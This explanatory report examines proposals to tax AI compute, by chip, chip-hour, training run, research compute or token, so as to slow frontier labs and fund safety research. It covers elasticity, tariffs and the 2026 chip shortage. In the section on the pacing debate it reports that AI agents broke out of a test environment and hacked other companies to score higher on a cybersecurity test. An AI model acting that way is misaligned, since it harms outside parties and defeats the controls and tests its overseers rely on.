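# Taxing AI compute to slow frontier development and fund safety research

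## What is a compute tax, and why use one to slow AI?

A compute tax is a tax on the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Most people who discussed such a tax in 2026 wanted it to raise money, usually to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. A smaller group, mostly people who fear that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, has offered ideas that together amount to a different plan, which is to make computing power so expensive that the leading companies develop new models more slowly, have outside auditors check what each company owes, and spend the proceeds on AI safety research. The plan has no single author, and its parts come from forum posts, papers in economics and law, and a debate about "pacing" AI that grew quickly in July 2026.

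### What the labs do with their chips

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors designed for AI work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and engineers size a training run by the total number of FLOP it takes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one unit into the other like this:

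chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, and is assumed to be 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would take about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 a chip-hour, the run would cost about $22 million, and a 100 per cent tax would add another $22 million.

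Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use part of their compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers or inside the company, and the rest for developing new models. Most of that research compute goes on work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it on those final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The share for final runs was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings made the estimate possible. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than big runs do, so the final runs' share of actual operations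 is probably higher. The figures also cover only three companies. Still, a tax on final runs alone would have missed about nine-tenths of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

Inference has since grown. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. It also estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a tax on every AI chip would fall on many companies far from the frontier.

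AI progress depends on researchers and their ideas as well as compute, but compute is easier for a government to track. A better training method can pass from one lab to another in conversation, and there is no direct way to measure a scientist's contribution. Chips are physical goods that companies buy by invoice and keep in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI used OpenAI's own figures for electrical capacity (about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025) to estimate that the company was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Chip sales can be tracked too. In its *Data Insights*, Epoch AI counted 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs shipped by the chip company Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026.

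Those ranges are too wide to base a tax bill on. But outsiders estimated them from public statements and financial filings, and an inspector with the purchase records would do far better. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder, since the same chip can serve a customer in the morning and run an experiment at night. A tax on research compute that exempts compute used to serve customers therefore needs auditors inside the labs.

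### Putting a price on harm

In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that impose costs on other people, an approach now called a Pigouvian tax. Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs $8 to make and sell, and does $3 of harm to others through second-hand smoke and taxpayer-funded hospital bills. A smoker willing to pay up to $9 buys it, although the full cost is $11. A $3 tax raises the price to $11, so that smoker stops, while one willing to pay $12 keeps buying and covers the harm. The government doesn't have to decide who may smoke. California went further after Proposition 56 in 2016, raising tobacco taxes and spending part of the revenue on school programmes against tobacco use (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The compute tax proposal is broadly similar, since it would tax AI compute to slow frontier development and use the revenue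 to fund safety research.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from frontier AI among the harms that could fit this pattern. Companies collect the profits of being first, but an AI system that escaped control or helped someone build a biological weapon would hurt people with no stake in those companies, including people not yet born. The right tax rate is hard to determine. A Pigouvian tax should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, and for a training run that harm is a probability times a loss. If a run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, the right tax is $100 million. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is $100 billion. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative, and nobody can currently tell those two cases apart. In practice, a tax meant to slow AI would have to start from how much slowing people want and work back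 to a rate, which is a looser approach than Pigou's.

Faivre and Cen set out three aims for an AI tax. One is to correct harm. Another is to redistribute some of the gains from AI to people it hurts, such as displaced workers or households near data centres whose electricity bills rise. The third is to pay for oversight, meaning the inspectors, testing tools and standards that AI laws rely on but do not fund. For scale, the US standards agency NIST received at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million for the centre that works on AI standards.

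The main aim of the slowdown proposal is correction. It also serves the oversight aim, because the revenue would pay for auditors, but funding research into safe AI goes further than Faivre and Cen do. Redistribution is not one of its aims. Faivre and Cen do not argue for slowing frontier development, and they list slower innovation as a reason against taxing AI. They do, however, explain why a tax meant to slow development would have to fall on compute. A token tax, which charges for the units of text that an AI service processes, covers customers' use of finished models but misses most of the work that goes into new ones.

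The aims of slowing AI and raising money can also conflict. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, argue that a tax which sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. They complain that a compute tax "discourages the very training that makes models better", which is the effect that people who want to slow AI are seeking. The conflict is most serious for people who want an AI tax to replace payroll taxes or pay for a basic income, because they need a large base that lasts, while auditors and safety researchers cost much less.

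### Forum posts and a hackathon

The idea of taxing compute to slow AI comes largely from online forums where people discuss whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. In one thread about how soon such AI might arrive, a commenter said that taxing GPUs would delay it in a fairly straightforward way. Others replied that even doubling the price of chips worldwide would delay it by only months, and that rival chipmakers would gain in countries without the tax.

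In 2023 two entrants in an AI policy hackathon worked out a fuller scheme. They taxed data and model size instead of chips. Leaving out an exemption for small models, the charge was

tax = P × D × γ

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the amount of training data in bytes, and γ is a price that regulators would set for each type of data. Multiplying the two quantities is what makes the tax selective. The entrants chose γ so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion. A skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then owe 73 cents. Anyone who trained an existing model further would pay the difference between the new total and the old one, so a company could not escape by splitting one big run into many small ones. GPU operators would keep usage logs for inspectors, and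 safety research was among the uses that the entrants suggested for the money. The brake, the inspections and the safety funding were already together in one proposal.

One reader objected that the comparison with carbon taxes fails. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, but in AI, the reader argued, the first company to reach a new level of capability does most of the damage. A later company that trains a similar model adds much less, yet the formula charges both the same. This is a weakness in any tax based on size alone. As a partial fix, the reader suggested charging only models above some fraction of the size of the current best. The reader also thought that perhaps five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race, few enough for an international body to license individually.

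The author of another post from that year wanted to reduce investment in AI by taxing its profits, and asked readers how feasible a rate of 80 per cent or more would be. Part of the revenue would fund non-profit safety research. The author counted about 400 safety researchers in 2022 and estimated that employing all of them at $400,000 each would cost $160 million a year, around 0.04 per cent of US corporate tax revenue. Gordon and Patel hold that a tax on true windfall profits doesn't reduce investment, which counts against using a profits tax to slow AI. But investors who expected an 80 per cent tax would have less reason to invest, because the prospect of enormous profits is a large part of why they invest now.

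A later law journal article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), proposed tax credits for safety research and escalating tax penalties for companies that do not comply, with the penalty money going to public safety research. The penalties would apply to noncompliance rather than compute use, so a company that complied could buy as much compute as it liked.

### The jobs debate takes over the name

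In spring 2026 the phrase "compute tax" spread quickly, but with a different purpose. The Wall Street Journal ran an explainer on 6 May (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article*, 2026). According to the summary in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), former presidential candidate Andrew Yang argued that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they absorb, and he wanted new revenue to go straight to ordinary people. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Journal that the idea had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". Korinek and Lee Lockwood have reviewed many ways to tax AI, and the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* credits them with separating taxes on the final users of AI from taxes on computing resources.

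Michel's hostile essay *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* quotes Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Automation here means employers replacing workers with AI. A tax on inference alone would slow that and could leave the labs' research untouched.

Politicians followed with tax proposals over the summer. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) collects the main federal proposals up to August 2026, and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports what other senators and executives asked for.

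| Politician | Tax base | Use of the money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Value of AI tokens (2%) or AI service revenue (3%), whichever yields more; rates rise with unemployment | Public job programmes | Osmonbekov |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity in data centres above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure | Leddy |
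| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Mainly people whom AI harms economically | Leddy |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | A public fund for Americans | Osmonbekov |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly by data-centre energy use | Workers | Osmonbekov |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure, environmental repair | Faivre and Cen |

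None of these proposals would charge by the chip or the chip-hour. Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, refers to chips and to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model only to determine which companies it covers. Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would end a tax break that lets companies write off the cost of AI data centres at once.

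Wyden's plan is the closest to a tax on compute. A company that runs its own chips for its own research has no sales to tax, so the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would assign the largest operators a minimum revenue, based on their equipment, rent, wages and electricity costs plus a mark-up. The tax would therefore reach research compute, but the rate would be in the low single digits, and the staff promise that the plan "will not end data center development".

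Everyone in the table wants money for workers, communities or the public at large. Sanders also has a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres, which would slow the build-out without a tax. The share tax could give the government some control too, since the commission holding the shares would appoint directors to promote public safety among other goals. But the share tax bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct, so it could not vote to make rival labs slow down together.

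### The pacing debate

People who want to slow frontier AI development gained a larger audience in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced a pause in model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

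An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after the disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. In the text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a tax. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, urging the labs in a letter to pace development together because of the danger of catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

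The slowdown plan's use of auditors draws heavily on this debate. Shortly after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. It called for third-party auditors, with the access of a privileged employee, to check how each lab divides its compute. The group preferred to regulate that division directly. It listed "taxing/subsidizing" as one way to influence a lab's behaviour, alongside minimum shares, absolute limits and outright bans, but did not propose a rate or design.

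Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested taxes for redistribution and other measures for slowing AI. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be redistributed. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that he would consider taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax to pay for a basic income. To slow frontier development, his plan of November 2026 relies on outside testing, government power to block risky training and waiting periods between models.

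## What would be taxed, and who would pay?

The base of a compute tax, meaning what the tax authority counts, could be chips, the hours chips run, the operations in a training run, the compute a lab uses for research, or the tokens customers buy. The choice of base determines who files a tax return, but not who ultimately bears the cost. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax by law, from the remitter, who sends in the money. Either may recover the cost by charging somebody else more.

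### Stocks and flows

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, sort AI taxes partly by whether they fall on a stock, such as the chips in a data centre at a given moment, or a flow, such as the tokens sold in a month. They class a compute tax as a tax on capital, because chips are machines that companies buy to produce other things. They class a token tax as a tax on consumption if only final customers pay it.

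They mainly want to raise money without holding back the economy. In the first of their two stages of AI progress, machines do much of the work but people still consume most of what the economy makes. For that stage they recommend taxing consumption, following a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government seeking revenue shouldn't tax the things businesses use to make other things. They would mostly save compute taxes for a second stage, in which AI systems own much of the capital and spend a growing share of output on their own purposes. Until then, they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would instead tax development first. The economist Brian Albrecht, who argues against the tax in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), allows that it may be sensible if you just want less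 AI.

The choice between taxing chip purchases and taxing chip use also affects timing. For a new chip that runs nonstop for five years (43,800 hours), a $10,000 levy at purchase costs the same as a tax of about 23 cents an hour, ignoring interest. But the levy doesn't cover chips that labs already own, and companies that expect it can stock up before it starts. An hourly tax applies to old and new chips from the first day. It also gives owners a reason to run their chips less, whereas a company that has already paid the levy doesn't reduce its tax by switching a chip off.

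A government could also tax the chips that companies already own, once and without warning. Korinek and Lockwood think a surprise tax on existing capital is a better way to raise money than a continuing tax on its returns, because owners have no time to change their behaviour, but they consider it impractical. Such a tax would not slow AI, because it would not change what owners do.

### The chip

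The seller or importer would file the return for a chip levy, reporting either the price of each chip or its computing performance. Few companies make or import AI chips, so there would be few returns to check. However, most of a worldwide levy would probably fall on users other than the leading labs.

The United States already has a levy on some AI chips. Since 15 January 2026 it has charged a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced ones, and the legal text, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), shows how a law can define them. It uses two measurements. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H800, with 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic,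 has a TPP of about 15,800. The other measurement is how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip is subject to the tariff if both numbers fall inside one of two narrow bands:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Upper band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The text contains no manufacturer's name, so the tariff applies to any company's chip with those specifications. But the bands have upper limits, and the tariff does not apply to chips with a TPP above 21,100. A tax meant to slow frontier labs would need a lower limit but no upper limit.

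The ceilings fit the tariff's purpose. *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD said they would pay the US government 15 per cent of their chip sales in China, apparently for older models. President Trump later offered to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25 per cent cut. Lawyers asked whether such a cut would break the US Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* reports that the government then required China-bound chips, which are made in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory. The chips owe the import tariff when they enter the country. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq (2026) concludes that the tariff essentially carries out the 25 per cent deal.

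Chip sellers could report total TPP as well as prices on a tax return, since the export rules already require them to add it up when they apply for a licence to sell these chips to China. According to the same briefing, an applicant must state how many units it has shipped in the United States and certify that the total TPP it exports to China and Macau stays below half of the total it ships to American users.

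At home, however, the tariff exempts nearly everyone a slowdown tax would target. It exempts chips for US data centres, research and development, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The data-centre exemption covers sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so it favours the biggest builders. The legal definition of research and development is broad enough to include a lab's experiments. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, though the ceilings would have exempted the most powerful chips anyway.

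The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department owed the president a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July and had not published one by late August. The administration has reportedly been working on a wider tariff that would cover servers. But a separate set of tariffs that it proposed on 25 November exempts chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. A Taiwanese news report from the same week, 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, says Washington had still not announced the wider rate. Taiwan's government said it had secured zero duty on chips within a quota and at most 15 per cent above it. If those terms hold, the United States could not use a tariff to double the price of Taiwanese chips without breaking a promise. A sales tax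 that applied equally to foreign chips and those made in the United States might avoid that problem.

### From the price of a chip to the price of compute

A 100 per cent levy on chips does not double the cost of compute, because a data centre also needs buildings, cooling, electricity and staff. The rise depends on three numbers:

rise in cost = levy rate × hardware's share of the cost × pass-through

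Pass-through is the share of a tax that ends up in the buyer's price instead of the seller's margin.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, calculates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25 per cent tariff on semiconductors and servers would amount to a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres. This implies that the hardware makes up about 62 per cent of construction cost (15.6 ÷ 25). A 100 per cent levy on it would therefore raise the cost of building a data centre by about 62 per cent if sellers passed on the full levy. If the cost of a chip-hour rose by the same proportion, a $2 chip-hour would cost about $3.25, or about $2.62 if sellers absorbed half of the levy.

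The 62 per cent is a rough guide. CCIA opposes the tariff, and its figure counts whole servers, so a levy on AI chips alone would add less. The figure also measures hardware's share of the cost of building a data centre, which differs from its share of the cost of running a chip for an hour. Electricity and staff lower the hourly share, but chips go out of date much sooner than buildings, which raises it. If hardware lasted five years and everything else lasted 15, $62 of hardware would cost $12.40 a year and the other $38 would cost $2.53. Hardware would then make up 83 per cent of the yearly cost before electricity and staff.

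It is also uncertain how much of the tax chipmakers would pass on to buyers. Korinek and Lockwood note that if chipmakers earn monopoly profits, taxing those profits is an efficient way to raise revenue, because they would still make chips without that extra income. But if chipmakers paid the tax out of their profits, labs would buy as many chips as before, so the tax would not slow AI development.

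### The chip-hour

Under a tax on chip-hours, the company running the data centre would file the tax return. Cloud companies already bill customers for chip time, so they could use those invoices to prepare the return for rented chips. The law would have to count an hour on a fast chip as more than an hour on a slow one, and specify whether the tax covers time when a customer has reserved a chip but left it idle.

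According to Faivre and Cen, the main weakness of taxing compute purchases is that a large company could avoid the tax by building its own data centre. They propose taxing all data-centre use instead, including a company's use of its own data centres. They argue that this tax has to be a fixed sum per unit, because compute that a company supplies to itself has no price on which to charge a percentage.

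Virginia has a similar tax on electricity. Since 1 July 2026, data-centre operators there have owed 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour they use, under a tax that runs for two years. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that electric utilities collect the tax through monthly bills, while data centres that generate their own power pay the tax on it to a state commission. The state kept its existing sales-tax breaks for data centres as part of the same compromise, according to KPMG's *Virginia* (2026).

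Virginia's tax on data centre electricity is easy to collect because the meters were already there. But a meter can't distinguish electricity used for a training run from electricity used to store a bank's records. The law excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026). It still covers many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

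The rate is also far too low to slow anyone down. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 1.2 cents to an hour on such a chip, or 0.6 per cent of a $2 price. The state wants a fixed sum, and operators share any revenue above $600 million a year. The tax would raise that amount at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that point, the more electricity the industry uses, the less it pays per kilowatt-hour. A tax meant to restrain growth would need a rate that holds steady or rises.

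### The training run

A tax on training runs would target frontier development more directly. The lab would file a return reporting the total FLOP used in each run above some size. Regulators already know this measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a paper arguing for research on token taxes, that both the EU's AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Biden used training FLOP as a stand-in for how capable and risky a model is. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a lab would owe $20 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

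A tax on chip-hours rewards labs for keeping their chips busier, while a tax on FLOP does not. The same run would take about 11 million hours on H800 chips at 25 per cent utilisation but about 8 million at 35 per cent, so the chip-hour tax would fall by more than a quarter and the FLOP tax would stay the same. Both taxes fall when better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that needs half as many FLOP as before to write the same 1,000 tokens. The FLOP tax halves, although the output is worth just as much. They count this against FLOP taxes because they want to tax the value of the work that AI takes over. It is also a problem for a slowdown, because a lab that found a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and pay less tax.

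The bigger difficulty is that a tax on final training runs would cover little of a lab's compute. If these runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, when research was half of the total, they used roughly 5 per cent of the company's compute. Labs could also keep each run just below a tax threshold, and Faivre and Cen expect companies to reorganise around any such cutoff.

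### Research compute

Taxing all of a lab's capabilities research compute would cover roughly half of OpenAI's compute instead of a twentieth, without taxing customers' use. The lab would file a return listing its chip-hours by purpose.

Chip-hours are hard to sort by purpose. To make synthetic training data, a lab has a finished model write large amounts of text, and the chips do the same work as when the model answers customers. A lab's own coding assistants are also doing inference when they answer an engineer's question, but the engineer may be building the next model. If the law also exempted safety research, somebody would have to decide whether an experiment on a model's ability to follow complicated instructions was for safety or for capabilities. Each of these decisions would affect the lab's tax bill, so the tax needs auditors inside the lab.

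Albrecht objects that any compute tax will define compute either so narrowly that companies relabel theirs to escape it, or so broadly that it "taxes everything with a processor". A chip training a language model surely counts, but it is less clear whether to tax one that renders a video game, or a phone that corrects its owner's spelling. A minimum chip performance and a minimum quantity would easily exclude the phone. Relabelling inside a lab is harder to prevent, because the lab decides what to call its own work.

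One way to avoid this problem is to tax research and other computing alike. Faivre and Cen suggest that a law could define AI companies by what they tell the market, so that a firm selling AI products would pay tax on all of its data-centre activity. Frontier labs would then gain nothing by labelling research as something else. But the tax would also cover the computing used to serve customers, and a lab could respond by serving fewer of them while continuing its research.

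### The token

A token tax is charged when a customer pays to use a finished model. In Irwin and colleagues' design, the tax is a percentage added to the provider's bill. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and tell the government how much tax is due. Only use by final consumers would be taxed, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, as would AI companies below a revenue threshold. The revenue would go to the customer's country, so countries without frontier labs would get a share.

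Tokens are an awkward unit to tax. Different models break the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count varies by language. Some models also produce long hidden reasoning that neither the customer nor an auditor can see. A dishonest provider could overcharge its customers while reporting fewer tokens to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies first try to check the count from outside. If that fails, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and if that also fails, auditors would get access to the model itself. Reliable methods for the first two steps don't yet exist, and a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own chips has no outside cloud company to count its tokens.

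The token tax would also do little to slow frontier development, by design. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging AI development, and they rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a FLOP tax. At most, a token tax might lower a lab's income and so leave it less to spend on research. Irwin and colleagues would welcome combining the two taxes, and a government that wanted both revenue and a slowdown could use the token tax for revenue and the FLOP tax for the slowdown.

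| Base | Who would file | What the return would count | Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Seller or importer | Chips, by price or performance | None already installed; all new chips |
| Chip-hour | Data-centre operator | Hours, adjusted for chip speed | All |
| Final training run | Lab | FLOP | About 5 per cent |
| Research compute | Lab | Chip-hours, by purpose | About half, less any exempt safety research |
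| Token | Cloud company | Tokens sold to consumers | Part of the other half |

### Rates and allowances

A chip levy can be a percentage of the price or a fixed sum per unit of performance. A percentage is simpler because the price is on the invoice and nobody has to measure performance. But it favours labs that design their own chips. Google designs its TPUs and Broadcom ships them, so there is still a delivery to tax, but the price need not include the profit margin that Nvidia adds when it sells a finished chip. If Nvidia charged $30,000 for a chip and a lab could get one of equal performance made for $12,000, a 100 per cent levy would add $30,000 to the Nvidia customer's bill and $12,000 to the lab's. That would give other labs a new reason to design their own chips. A levy of $1 per unit of TPP would charge both buyers the same amount, about $15,800 if the chips matched the H800.

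The two kinds of rate also have different effects as chips improve. If next year's chip has twice the TPP at the same price, a percentage levy raises the same amount per chip, so the tax on each operation halves, while a levy per unit of TPP raises twice as much per chip. For a slowdown, a fixed sum per unit is better on both counts, though chip designers would try to build chips that do well on AI work but score low on whatever the law measures.

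Small users are fairly easy to protect if the tax is on use. A chip-hour tax could give every company an allowance of 100 million H100 hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips around the clock. Most universities and start-ups would owe nothing. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would use about 15 billion hours if they ran all year, and the allowance would cover less than 1 per cent of that. An allowance would also spare the many companies that buy a finished model and train it a little further. Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on every kind of training would discourage this useful work. The law would have to add up the use of all companies under common ownership, or a lab could split into several companies and claim an allowance for each.

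An allowance is harder to apply to a chip levy, because an importer may not know who will end up using the chip. The January tariff exempts chips for use by start-ups, which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) describes as companies with less than $1 billion in yearly revenue. It leaves officials to decide whether importers must certify the end use. If they must, someone has to check that the chip stays with the certified user. The alternative is to charge everyone and refund small users, but they would have to pay the levy up front.

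Rates can also rise with use. Suppose the first 100 million hours are free, the hours from there to 1 billion are taxed at $1 each, and further hours at $2. A company using 200 million hours would pay $100 million, an average of 50 cents an hour. A company using 2 billion would pay $2.9 billion, or $1.45 an hour, and would save $2 in tax for each hour it cut. Progressive rates put most of the tax on the largest developers, which fits the argument that the first company to reach a new level of capability does most of the damage. If the top rate is steep enough, almost every company will limit its use to avoid it, and the tax will work much like a cap.

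## Would AI companies buy less compute if it cost more?

The main objection to taxing compute to slow AI development is that labs want compute so much that they would pay the tax and continue at the same pace. Whether that is right depends on how much buyers cut back when the price rises, and on whether a tax would raise the price at all while chips are scarce.

### Elasticity

The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. If buyers respond to a 1 per cent rise by cutting their purchases by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity is 0.3. Over a large change, these small steps compound. It takes about 70 rises of 1 per cent to double a price, and 70 cuts of 0.3 per cent leave about 81 per cent of the original quantity. The general rule is

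new quantity = old quantity × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

| Elasticity | Fall in compute bought if the price doubles | Change in total spending, tax included | Price needed to halve purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | Up 62% | 10 times the old price |
| 1 | 50% | None | 2 times |
| 2 | 75% | Down 50% | 1.4 times |

The last column matters most for setting a tax rate. If the elasticity is 2, a 41 per cent rise in the price of compute halves purchases. If it is 0.3, compute has to become ten times as expensive to halve them, and nobody has seen how labs behave at such prices. These falls are relative to what companies would have bought without the tax. Since purchases are growing fast, a taxed lab might still buy more compute every year, but reach each level of purchases later than it would have without the tax.

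How much a chip levy raises the price of compute depends partly on hardware's share of the cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, cites Bank of America research that puts chips, servers and other IT equipment at about 80 per cent of a data centre's upfront cost, compared with the 62 per cent implied by the technology lobby's figures. If a 100 per cent levy on the equipment raised the price of compute by 80 per cent, purchases would fall by 16 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, 44 per cent at 1 and 69 per cent at 2.

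### When factories can't make more chips

Those figures assume full pass-through. While chips are scarce, sellers might have to absorb the tax instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $6,000 to make, factories can make a million a year, and buyers want exactly a million at a price of $30,000. The government charges sellers a levy of $10,000 a chip. If sellers add the levy to the price, buyers want fewer than a million chips and some go unsold. Competing sellers would then cut their prices until they were back at $30,000, of which they would keep $20,000. The labs would have as many chips as before. The same holds for any levy up to $24,000, because sellers still cover their $6,000 cost. None of the levy is passed through to buyers, so the government collects up to $24 billion a year without slowing AI development.

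The $24,000 is a ceiling because a seller with few rivals, such as Nvidia, can choose to sell fewer chips at a higher price, and a larger levy on each chip makes that more attractive. If buyers were already willing to pay more than $30,000, sellers could add the levy to the price and still sell a million chips, so pass-through would be high without any fall in sales.

The example also assumes that every buyer in the world pays the levy. If only the United States charged it, a seller who could get $30,000 in another country would not accept $20,000 from an American buyer. American buyers would pay nearly all of the levy, and some of the chips would go to other countries.

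A tax that applied only to research compute could slow development even if chip factories kept running at full capacity. Using a chip for research would cost more than using it to serve customers, so companies would move some chips out of research and into serving customers.

### The shortage of 2026

Chips were scarce for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that cloud companies had no chips of any type left to rent on demand. In April, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reported that renting one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier.

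H100 rents fell 41 per cent from their May peak in early summer before partly recovering, according to Flight's *Elastic Expectations* (2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities. By October, H200 rents had risen 160 per cent since January according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and 143 per cent according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report that cites the same data provider. The cloud company Nebius expected to sell all the capacity it will open in 2027, according to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* (2026), a Korean news report.

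OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are short of compute. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal the company was shelving projects because it could not get enough compute. Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

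Rents rose by half while every chip stayed busy because demand grew faster than supply. This doesn't prove that demand is inelastic, because factories had already made a fixed number of chips, and the owners would have rented them all out at either $2.75 or $4.08. We can learn little from the higher rents about how much compute labs would give up if the price rose for some other reason. The rents do show that a levy would have met the conditions of the million-chip example, because sellers were earning far more than they needed to keep selling.

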